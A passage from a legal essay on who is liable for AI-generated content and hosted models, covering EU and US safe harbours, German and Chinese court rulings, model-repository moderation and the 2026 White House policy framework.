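Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal information a user provided if the host has no actual knowledge of it and, once it does, acts quickly to remove it. A host facing a claim for damages also loses the exemption if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Because the rule extends to defamation, Dr Reed, the dentist in the earlier examples, could use it to get a patient's false review removed. In the United States, Section 230 would let the site leave the review up.

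Article 7 lets a company look for illegal content voluntarily without losing protection for doing so, whereas Prodigy was treated as a publisher because it moderated posts. Article 8 forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. Courts can still order a host to stop a particular infringement. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a national court to order the removal of posts equivalent to one already found unlawful, if the host could identify them without making a new judgment about each one.

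### Who supplied the words

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) concluded in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that none of the four American safe harbours is likely to apply to generative AI in most cases. Most of their reasons also apply to the European rules.

| Activity | US rule | EU rule | Why a model's answer does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying data | 512(a) | Article 4 | The company must pass material on unchanged, and a model composes it |
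| Caching | 512(b) | Article 5 | The copy must be a temporary one of something another person put online |
| Storing uploads | 512(c) | Article 6 | A user must have supplied the material |
| Linking | 512(d) | No separate rule | The company must send the user to material elsewhere, and a model's answer contains it |

Storage comes closest to fitting, because 512(c) does not require the copy to be temporary or wholly unaltered. Users give AI companies prompts, and some companies let customers upload examples to retrain a model. If a customer uploads a pirated novel for that purpose, the company is storing it at the customer's direction, much as a video site would. But a user who asks for a picture of Elsa from Disney's *Frozen* has supplied only the request. Lee and colleagues make a similarly narrow exception for linking. An AI search tool that links to a pirated film might be protected for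 the link, but it is unclear whether it would be protected for the summary above it.

Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reach the same conclusion for European hosting. Article 6 covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", and they cite an earlier paper by Philipp Hacker and colleagues, which pointed out that people who prompt a model are requesting information and can hardly be said to provide it. As under Section 230, the company's best argument would come from a case like the one in which the former patient dictated his accusation against Dr Reed.

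### What a notice could identify

A doctor who complains about an online review can give the host the page's address. If a chatbot tells someone that the licensing board suspended the doctor, she may have only a screenshot. The company may have stored that conversation in the user's account, but deleting it would only hide the claim from someone who has already read it. The chatbot might still make the same accusation in different words to the next person who asks.

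One way to preserve notice-and-takedown is to treat a notice as covering only the exact prompt or output that the complainant reports. Lee and colleagues think this takes the comparison with web hosts too literally. An exact-match rule suits a web host, which retrieves particular files, but a model can produce endless variations. The alternative is a notice that covers a character, such as Elsa from *Frozen*. That is far broader than an ordinary takedown notice, and the company would have to decide how closely a blonde princess may resemble Elsa and whether a given picture is a parody.

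On a video site, an uploader can argue in a counter-notice that her video is parody. No one is in that position when an image generator blocks pictures of Elsa, because the block affects future users, who never hear of Disney's complaint and have no picture to restore. The repeat-infringer policy fits generated output a little better, because a company can close the account of someone who keeps requesting copies of protected characters. But it doesn't help when a model draws Elsa for a user who asked only for an ice princess.

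### What removal would mean

A video site can remove a film by deleting its file, but a model has no separate file for Disney's Elsa. Training adjusts a huge number of weights, and the model's ability to draw her depends on many of them together. The model can therefore generate her image again after any number of complaints.

To keep its model from drawing Elsa, a company can refuse prompts that contain her name, but users can describe her without it. The company can also compare finished pictures with known images of her and reject close matches, or it can retrain the model. Retraining may remove too much. Lee and colleagues explain that it might mean steering the model away from cartoon characters with blond hair and blue dresses, which would leave it unable to draw Alice in Wonderland or Cinderella at the ball. In 2024, they described removing single concepts from a model as a new research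 area. A court could order a company to prevent infringing pictures and let its engineers choose the method, but Lee and colleagues expect a model's lawful and unlawful outputs to be harder to separate than lawful and unlawful videos on YouTube.

False statements about people are harder to filter than cartoon characters, because no visible feature distinguishes a false sentence from a true one. A filter that blocked every answer mentioning Dr Reed would stop the false statement about her suspension, but it would also stop people looking up her surgery's opening hours or learning of a genuine finding against her. The court in *Zeran* feared that services would delete whatever anyone complained about. A filter on a name goes further by suppressing statements that nobody has complained about.

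An early version of the problem arose in the English case *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). Google's search snippets had attached words such as "scam" to a training company's courses. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of the snippets, even after it had received complaints. The process was automatic, and Google could block only particular web addresses, so it could not ensure that the words would never reappear.

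Binns and Edwards accept that OpenAI would have similar trouble guaranteeing that a false statement never recurred. But they doubt the judge's conclusion. Companies carefully design and tune their systems for commercial ends, so automation is a poor reason to treat the results as nobody's doing. An Australian court had already refused to follow the English decision, reasoning that search engines operate just as their owners intend.

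Companies and victims can therefore both cite the difficulty of removal. A company can argue that the law should not demand what the company cannot do. A victim can answer that a company should pay for its product's mistakes if it released the product knowing it couldn't correct them. Notice and takedown avoids this dispute for hosts because deletion is easy and usually works.

### German rulings on chatbot statements

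German courts have had to decide whether a generated answer counts as the provider's own statement. In a brief interim order, Hamburg's regional court ruled against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). Grok had replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that depended on state money, including Campact. Campact, a campaigning group, denies receiving any, and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim was true. The court held that xAI had made the claim its own by presenting it on Grok's account. It rejected the idea that readers discount a machine's claims, noting that Grok describes its statements as based on facts. The order does not discuss the hosting exemption.

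The Munich injunction over Google's AI Overviews, described earlier, directly addresses the exemption. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the two publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. The publishers said that a search on 10 February still produced an overview with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The text later changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

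Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information and so had no duty to act until someone told it of an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had applied that rule to ordinary search results in 2018, because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists and cannot readily check their claims. The Munich judges thought overviews were different because Google can check its own summary against the linked pages without contacting anyone. People can also search the web without overviews, so liability for overviews would not threaten search itself.

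The court concluded that Google could not use the Article 6 exemption because it had acted as more than a host. It also refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. The linked websites had never accused the publishers of anything, so the publishers could not sue them, and a narrow duty for Google might have left the publishers with nobody to sue. Google had pointed out that readers could follow the links and check. The court answered that a speaker remains responsible for a self-contained false statement even if further research would expose it, as with a misleading headline on a magazine's cover.

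The judges considered whether a duty to check should begin only after a complaint. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources. Under such a duty, a company that received a complaint would have to check whether the sources support the answer, instead of removing the answer. This suits AI search better than chatbots in general, because the company has nothing to compare an answer with if it cites no pages.

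The publishers won an injunction, which requires no proof of fault under German law. The court noted that the EU exemptions do not prevent such orders. The finding that Google was not a host would therefore matter more in a suit for damages. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

A higher court in Hamm ruled against a deployer in the same month. A cosmetic surgery clinic used a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. The chatbot described the two doctors who ran the clinic as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). A consumer association sued. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible for what it said, regardless of the data behind it (DLA Piper, 2026). The judgment was not yet final in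 June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The judgment leaves open whether the model's developer would also have been liable.

A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained about AI-generated search content on imitations of its scents. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two decisions by the law firm Grünecker, explains that the Berlin judges refused to treat the summaries as the search company's own commercial communication. They reasoned that users understand such text as a digest of other websites and that the company merely provides the technical framework.

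The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, while the Munich publishers complained of false accusations. A reader can know that a text summarises other sites and still believe what it says about a publisher. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and doubts that putting information into natural language should by itself make it the search company's own statement. That objection is fair against the part of the Munich judgment that relies on Google's wording and layout, but weaker against the judges' main point, that the accusations were new.

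### Tools with lawful uses

When a user commits the wrong, a plaintiff suing a company that the safe harbours don't cover must often prove secondary liability. American courts have made this hard to prove against companies whose products have many lawful uses.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because some buyers of its Betamax video recorder used it to copy films unlawfully. The Supreme Court held that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording television programmes to watch later.

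In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added a limit by holding that a company that actively encourages infringement can be liable even if its product has lawful uses. Failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself. Grokster distributed file-sharing software that could be used lawfully, but people mostly used it to swap music and films. The company had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for piracy, and its business depended on heavy use.

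*Twitter v. Taamneh*, the 2023 case about ISIS, applied similar reasoning to aiding and abetting, the form of secondary liability for people who help a wrongdoer. The defendant must consciously take part in the wrong to help it succeed. The social media companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their indifference to its presence did not amount to participation. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers on the same principle. They knew that some dealers sold guns illegally to cartels, but Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers joined in those sales.

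### Cox v. Sony

These cases left copyright owners with one promising argument, that a company is responsible if it keeps serving customers it knows are infringing. The Supreme Court rejected it on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices of connections used to share songs illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but in that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

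All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, a form of secondary liability. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended its customers to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the company induced infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough, even if the company fails to act.

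Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed only with the result. Sotomayor would have kept aiding-and-abetting liability available in copyright cases and let courts infer intent when a company is practically certain that a particular person will infringe. Cox was not liable under her test because each notice identified only an internet connection, which might serve a family or an entire college dormitory, and Cox could not tell who had used it.

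An AI company that can see a user's account and requests would often be more likely to be held liable under that test. Under the majority's rule, this extra knowledge matters only if the company also encouraged infringement or built its service for it.

The decision also undercuts a theory Lee and colleagues put forward two years earlier. Relying on the case against Napster, they argued that once Disney notified an image service about Elsa, the service would have to prevent similar pictures or become liable for its users' infringement. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as seemingly rejecting the standard such arguments depend on, which bases liability on knowledge plus a material contribution. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service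 also expects copyright owners to find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do.

Sotomayor's main complaint concerned Section 512, in which Congress offered internet providers protection in exchange for a policy on repeat infringers. She argued that a provider with no realistic risk of liability has no reason to maintain such a policy. In her example, a provider can sell a connection without risk to a customer who says a rival cut him off for piracy. Thomas replied that Section 512 creates only defences, not liability. He may be right about the statute, but her point about incentives stands. It applies to any safe harbour that a legislature might offer AI developers, because they will accept burdensome conditions only if they would otherwise face a serious risk of losing in court.

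### A developer who knows that some users misuse its model

Suppose a developer publishes a report saying that criminals have used its chatbot to write scams. The developer knows about as much as the gun manufacturers did, who knew that some sales were illegal but not which ones. The chatbot has plenty of lawful uses, and the developer has not promoted it for fraud. The scam victim from the opening example would therefore have little chance of proving that the developer aided the fraud. Her chances would improve if the developer had given a known scammer special help.

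*Cox* concerns only copyright, and in *Taamneh* the Supreme Court interpreted a federal terrorism statute. State courts can define aiding and abetting differently in a fraud case, though many may find the Court's reasoning persuasive.

Even in copyright, *Cox* protects a company only from liability for someone else's infringement. Cox's subscribers copied the songs, and Cox provided the connection. When an image generator draws Elsa, a court might decide that the company running it made the copy. The company would then be a direct infringer, and its lack of intent would be no defence. Lee and colleagues raise a similar possibility for open-weight models. A model may contain enough of a protected work for a court to treat the model itself as an unlawful copy. *Sony* would not then protect the developer, because the video recorders in that case were sold without films in them.

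The justices also left vicarious liability unchanged. A company is vicariously liable if it can stop an infringement and profits directly from it, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. An AI company can usually stop its service from answering, so the dispute would be about whether it profits directly. The appeals court in *Cox* found no direct profit because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Many chatbot subscriptions also charge a flat fee, but a copyright owner might show that people chose a service because it would draw Disney's characters.

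Outside copyright, none of these decisions prevents a negligence claim, such as the negligent entrustment claim against OpenAI, because negligence does not require an intent to help anyone.

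## Websites that host other people's models

Section 230 and notice-and-takedown rules suit a model in an online repository much better than they suit a chatbot's answer. Hugging Face, the largest general-purpose repository, held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the watchdog AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Civitai, a smaller company, specialises in image models that its users have adapted.

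### What people upload

Some users upload a complete set of weights, often a modified version of a model that a large company released. Others upload a small add-on file, usually made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), that adapts an existing model to one person, character or drawing style.

A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. Ordinary retraining can change every number in a grid *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, so that the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is eight columns wide and *A* is eight rows deep, together they hold 65,536, or one for every 256 in *W*. A LoRA therefore takes little computing power to train and is easy to share, but a LoRA of an actress's face, for example, produces nothing until someone loads it into the base model it modifies.

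*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models and add-ons for making deepfakes of particular people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% depicted women.

A LoRA resembles a user's post because its maker finished it before anyone else asked for it, and it sits at one address under the uploader's account name. The site wrote none of it and can delete it. But a LoRA can do things a post cannot, and *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) treats a model as both content and a tool. A model is content to the extent that it has memorised its training data. The open language model GPT-J, for example, could reproduce at least 1% of its training text. If simple prompts bring out an illegal picture or a pirated text, Gorwa and Veale see little reason to treat the model differently from a compressed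 file containing the same thing.

An image model is harder to judge than a single fake picture of a woman, which is either lawful or unlawful, because the model can make any number of pictures, perhaps most of them innocent. Some criminal laws don't distinguish between the two. British law on child abuse images covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent picture, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would fall within it.

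### Whether the law protects the host

Suppose a stranger trains a LoRA on photographs of Dr Reed, the dentist from the earlier examples, and uploads it to a repository. Someone else downloads it and makes fake nude pictures of her at home. If she sues the repository under state law for carrying the file, Section 230 probably bars the claim, because the uploader provided the file and she is suing the site for publishing it. After *Zeran*, having complained to the site would not help her. She might argue that a LoRA is a dangerous product and not "information", but that argument works better against the uploader, who designed it.

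The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires many sites to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement applies to images, not to files of model weights such as LoRAs.

Section 512 gives copyright owners a better tool. Disney can give a repository the address of a LoRA that draws Elsa, the site can delete the file, and the uploader can send a counter-notice. Disney may still have to show that the LoRA is itself an unlawful copy, a question courts have not settled. If it is not, Disney's case depends on what people do with the file after downloading it, and since *Cox* a host is not liable for that merely because it knew about it.

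In the European Union, the hosting exemption should cover a stored model until the host learns that it is illegal. Gorwa and Veale explain that the knowledge must be specific enough for a "diligent economic operator" to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual investigation. Moderators can check a photograph by looking at it, but they may have to run a model to find out what it does, perhaps with the right prompt and a particular base model. Gorwa and Veale doubt that evidence needing scientific analysis would normally meet the test. A host could therefore keep its exemption for an illegal model because nobody had made the illegality obvious, and an uploader can make it harder to recognise by choosing an uninformative file name. Gorwa and Veale suggest that repositories publish a standard form setting out what evidence a complaint about a model should contain.

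This changes when the site also runs the model. Hugging Face has 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything, and it charges some Space owners by the hour for hardware. Civitai sells a virtual currency, Buzz, that users spend on generating images. If someone uses such a page to make a fake nude of Dr Reed, she is suing over a picture that the site's own or rented computers created.

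The site can reply that one user supplied the model, another supplied the photograph and the request, and it provided only the computing power. That is a better argument than Meta had in *Bouck*, because Meta built the tool itself. The argument fits Spaces, whose creators write their own code, better than a generator where the site picks the models and sells each image. Section 512(c) and the EU exemption look like even weaker defenses, because they protect the storage of what users provide, and the site is doing more than that here. If the user then posts the picture in the site's gallery, storing it there is ordinary hosting.

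Ranking models by popularity probably doesn't weaken a site's legal protection in the United States, given how courts have treated search results, Yelp's star ratings and the distribution of Meta's advertisements. The EU's Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace can lose its exemption from liability by helping sellers present or promote their offers. It later held, in a case about YouTube, that automatic indexing and recommendations are not enough to lose the exemption. A "trending" list is therefore safer than a page of models that staff have picked and promoted.

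A website does not lose Section 230 protection just by paying the person who made the content. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a court protected AOL from a libel claim over a story by a gossip columnist it paid every month. But in *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court refused to protect a website that paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, because the site had sought the very material that was unlawful.

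Civitai has come close to that line. In November 2023 it let users offer "bounties", paid in virtual currency, for the best model of a chosen style or person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found that many targets were celebrities and influencers, almost all women, and at least one was a private person. Civitai could argue that its users chose the targets and funded the rewards. A site that set such a bounty itself would have a much weaker defense, and in a copyright case the offer might show the encouragement that *Cox* still requires.

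### How repositories moderate

Gorwa and Veale studied Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that the companies made up rules as scandals arose. In 2022 a YouTuber, Yannic Kilcher, trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and let it post there more than 30,000 times. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which had no content policy covering it. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed leaving the model up with more warnings and no online demo. Staff then blocked it altogether because they found no licence or access restriction that would confine it to research.

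A host can judge a model by what its maker intended, by how people have misused it, or by what it is capable of. Intention is the easiest to check, since the title and description often reveal it, but makers can easily hide it. In 2023 Civitai sent new pictures to a human moderator if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting a real person or a minor. Gorwa and Veale point out that people making abuse images on purpose are unlikely to apply a label that triggers review.

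Hosts can also remove too much. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. Staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of some underlying software. The company later said the takedown request came from the rightsholder, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there had been official pressure. Much of the satire such a model produces would be lawful outside China, and model licences contain many kinds of clauses that a host could enforce in this way.

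**Civitai and the card companies.** Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 because it was about to lose its income. It banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped creators from earning money on likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor, and the site had to pause card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

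On 22 May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images depicting real people, including harmless ones. In *Policy Update* (2025), it described the change as a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that Civitai also blamed new laws in America and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July, also under pressure from payment companies.

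Section 230 does not stop a payment company from dropping a site. The resulting rule was also much blunter than a court's would probably have been, since it treats a family-friendly picture of a politician the same as a fake nude of a private citizen. Neither the politician nor the uploader could appeal to a judge.

In 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities, although the site already prohibited sexual content made without the subject's consent.

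The AI Forensics study, published on 28 July 2026, focused on Spaces. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output for explicit material, and none checked users' requests. The researchers then prompted the models behind leading image-editing Spaces to make a clothed woman in an artificial photograph topless, and seven of the nine models did.

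To see what visitors wanted, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound, because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. It is hard to be so sure.

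Mainstream chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse these requests, as Stan (2026) notes in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, so people who want such pictures have a reason to go elsewhere. Someone who gets an error may also reword the request and try again, and both attempts would be counted. The share for Hugging Face as a whole could be much lower, but the experiment shows that people find these tools without advertising.

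Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. In a 30 July letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviews Spaces and how many it had removed. She cited press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform.

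Models for hacking raise the same problem of intention. Hugging Face bans models designed to break into computers, and in early October 2026 it removed one that had been marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found others with similar marketing still online. In July the site also hosted more than 6,500 models advertised by their makers as uncensored or stripped of safeguards. Security researchers have lawful uses for some of these, so banning them all would be hard to defend. It is less clear why Hugging Face would remove one model marketed for attacks and leave others like it online.

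### The Ultraman case in Hangzhou

Chinese courts have gone further than American ones in deciding what a model platform owes to the people its users harm. In the leading case, a Shanghai company with rights to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, sued Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology in February 2024 for copyright infringement and unfair competition. One Hangzhou court ruled that September and a higher one on 30 December, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

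The defendant ran a site whose name translates as Tentacle AI. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRAs (model add-ons) on them there and published the LoRAs. Other users could then apply an Ultraman LoRA to make new pictures. The site stored, ran and displayed the LoRAs, and rewarded the people who made them.

The Hangzhou Internet Court accepted that users, not the platform, had created and distributed the infringing pictures, as Hogan Lovells explains. But the court rejected the platform's safe harbour defence and held it liable for contributing to the users' infringement because it had failed to take reasonable care.

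China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) explains how the judges decided what care was reasonable. They considered the type of service, its business model and the cost of prevention, and expected the operator to understand how people used the platform. They gave weight to the platform's income from membership fees and the incentives it offered for publishing models. Ultraman is also famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the home page, in category listings and on the covers of the LoRAs, where the operator could have seen them without opening a model.

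According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the appeal court agreed that the platform should have known what its users were doing and had not taken effective steps to prevent it. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the platform had to delete the Ultraman pictures and LoRAs, stop offering them, take measures against further infringement and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,000).

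Under *Cox*, the same platform would probably have escaped contributory liability in the United States unless its rewards amounted to encouraging infringement. The Hangzhou test is closer to negligence and lets a court require more care from a site that earns money from the models than from one that only stores them.

Two other Chinese cases show how much a platform's liability depends on its role and conduct. In an earlier Ultraman case, a Guangzhou court held a website directly liable for infringing pictures that its own service had generated. It awarded 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held a user liable for copying Medusa, a character from an animated series, but cleared the platform. Chambers reports that the platform had a complaints system and copyright clauses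 in its user agreement, and that the court found no evidence of fault. If those two precautions are enough in most cases, the duty in the Hangzhou case is not very demanding.

### Removing a model that people have already copied

The Hangzhou platform could comply with much of the order against it by deleting files, since users trained and ran the LoRAs on its site. Deleting a model achieves less once users have downloaded it, because they can upload their copies elsewhere.

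When Civitai banned models of real people, users saved copies before they disappeared, and in July 2025 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale report that copies of DeepNude, an app that undressed women in photographs, were still on GitHub four years after its creator withdrew it in 2019. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to its LLaMA model, somebody put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host to receive a complaint.

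Removal can still reduce misuse, because most people use the easiest tool they can find. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos online come disproportionately from a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a few sites, including Civitai. Removing a model from those sites may stop someone who wanted to type a name into a search box, though it will not stop a determined person with a powerful computer.

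A host can also block exact copies of a removed file by comparing digital fingerprints, though a trivial change to the file defeats this. It can search titles and descriptions for warning signs, or pay staff to test suspicious models. Hugging Face lets uploaders require contact details before a download, but Gorwa and Veale say such checks may be "friction theatre" when nobody verifies the answers. In 2023 they worried that repositories were too small to examine models properly. That concern is weaker for Hugging Face now that the chipmaker Nvidia is buying it.

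Hosts have the most control over models they run themselves. Hugging Face may not be able to scan every picture that 1.5 million Spaces produce, but it could test the Spaces. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, by Bouchaud and Faddoul, describes a way to detect automatically which ones can make intimate fakes. People also make sexual images lawfully, so the test has to check whether the person in the original photograph is still recognisable in the output, as well as whether the output is explicit. Hugging Face can switch off a Space that fails, which immediately ends access for everyone using it through a browser.

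## The proposal to regulate uses and shield developers, and the White House framework of 2026

Supporters of end-use regulation want the law to target the people who use models, partly because nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact a version of this idea.

### The case for regulating use

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made the argument early, in April 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a safety bill for large models. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard wrote that a model's creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it harmfully, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor could.

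Howard's point is strongest where the harm depends on facts unavailable to the model. To prevent every phishing email like the one in the opening example, a developer would have to stop its model from writing security warnings at all. Howard also predicted that if the law made the creators of general-purpose tools liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to create them.

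*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives a fuller version. Perault argues that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it. No single law governs how companies build computers, and Congress helped the internet grow without regulating TCP/IP, the protocol that lets computers exchange data. People who broke the law through a website or an email were still liable. Laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade have no exception for AI, so a fraudster who uses a chatbot is already liable. In Perault's view, rules on how engineers train models would raise costs without changing that liability.

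Those costs would fall hardest on start-ups. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to comply with a complicated statute, while start-ups already struggle to pay for computing power and skilled staff. If only a few companies can build models, Perault adds, consumers will have fewer models to choose from.

a16z invests in technology start-ups, so it has a financial interest in this argument. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports that its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each to a campaign network that wants one federal law to preempt state AI laws. The argument about fixed costs is still sound. But it supports exempting small companies better than it supports shielding large ones.

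Perault also compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, and legislators don't dictate how to make one. But hammer makers have no immunity, and a person injured because a careless maker let the head come loose can sue. A suit against the maker over an assault would normally fail under ordinary law, as suits against car dealers over their customers' bad driving do, so a developer who wanted only the same treatment would not need a new statute.

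Perault is mainly arguing against new rules on development, not against negligence suits. His argument supports a shield only if one also accepts Howard's claim that general-purpose tools could not survive ordinary liability. That claim is harder to believe because victims already face many obstacles in proving duty, causation or a defect. The better argument for a shield is that legal fees could bankrupt a small developer even if it won in court.

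### What regulators would do instead

Howard wanted rules for AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. The duties would fall on the deployer, so a hospital that used a model to decide which patients to see first might have to test it on its own patients' records and report failures to a health regulator.

Perault puts more weight on enforcing existing law. He suggests giving technical training to prosecutors who build cases about AI misuse and improving how agencies share information. He would accept new laws if they address risks supported by evidence and their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including harm to competition.

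The two programmes would leave a victim in different positions. Howard's would create duties that someone might breach, and a regulator could step in before anyone came to harm. Perault's depends largely on how much money legislators give investigators. If a legislature shielded developers and then failed to fund enforcement, victims would lose a possible defendant and get nothing in return.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

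The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), released on 20 March, is a list of recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. It largely follows the argument for regulating how AI is used. Congress would not create a new federal AI rulemaking body. Existing regulators would oversee AI in the sectors they already know, alongside industry-led standards.

Some of the recommendations concern particular harmful uses. The White House wants more law enforcement against AI impersonation scams that target older people. It also asks Congress to consider protecting people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. Other recommendations put duties on companies. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages and include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. But in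 the part on minors, the White House also warns Congress against "open-ended liability" that could lead to excessive litigation.

The last part concerns the states. Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states could not:

- regulate AI development, which the White House considers an inherently interstate matter with implications for foreign policy and national security;
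- "unduly burden" people's use of AI for something that would be lawful without it; or
- "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

States would keep their zoning powers over data centres and their control over how their own agencies use AI. They would also keep their traditional powers to enforce "laws of general applicability against AI developers and users", including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

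The ban on regulating development would threaten several state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models). Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that an earlier attempt at preemption would have erased California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before they took effect. She says it would also have deprived Illinois of the country's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of frontier AI companies.

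The limit on burdening use is hard to reconcile with a policy of regulating use. Lending is lawful without AI, so a bank could argue that a state unduly burdens a lawful activity by requiring a loan officer to approve AI lending decisions. The White House would therefore restrict states' AI-specific rules on use as well as development, and it would create no federal agency to write replacements. A state could still enforce its ordinary discrimination law if the bank's software rejected people because of their race.

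### Whether a negligence suit would survive

The White House's wording would be difficult to apply to the suits against OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. The shooting was a third party's unlawful conduct, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI's model was involved. If Congress enacted the wording, Florida could not "penalize" OpenAI for the gunman's crime. But states could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers, including negligence law.

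The plaintiffs would argue that damages compensate them for OpenAI's own carelessness and do not penalise it for what the gunman did. On that reading, the limit would stop a state from fining developers whenever their users break the law, and might also bar secondary liability, but it would still allow negligence claims.

OpenAI could answer that there would be no lawsuit without the crime, and that a large award affects a company much as a fine does. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where it held that a federal statute that stopped states from adding "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also barred an injured patient's negligence claim. "Penalize" is narrower than "requirements", which helps the plaintiffs. But the exception for general laws refers to the states' "police powers", a term that fits a case brought by a state attorney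 general better than a private suit.

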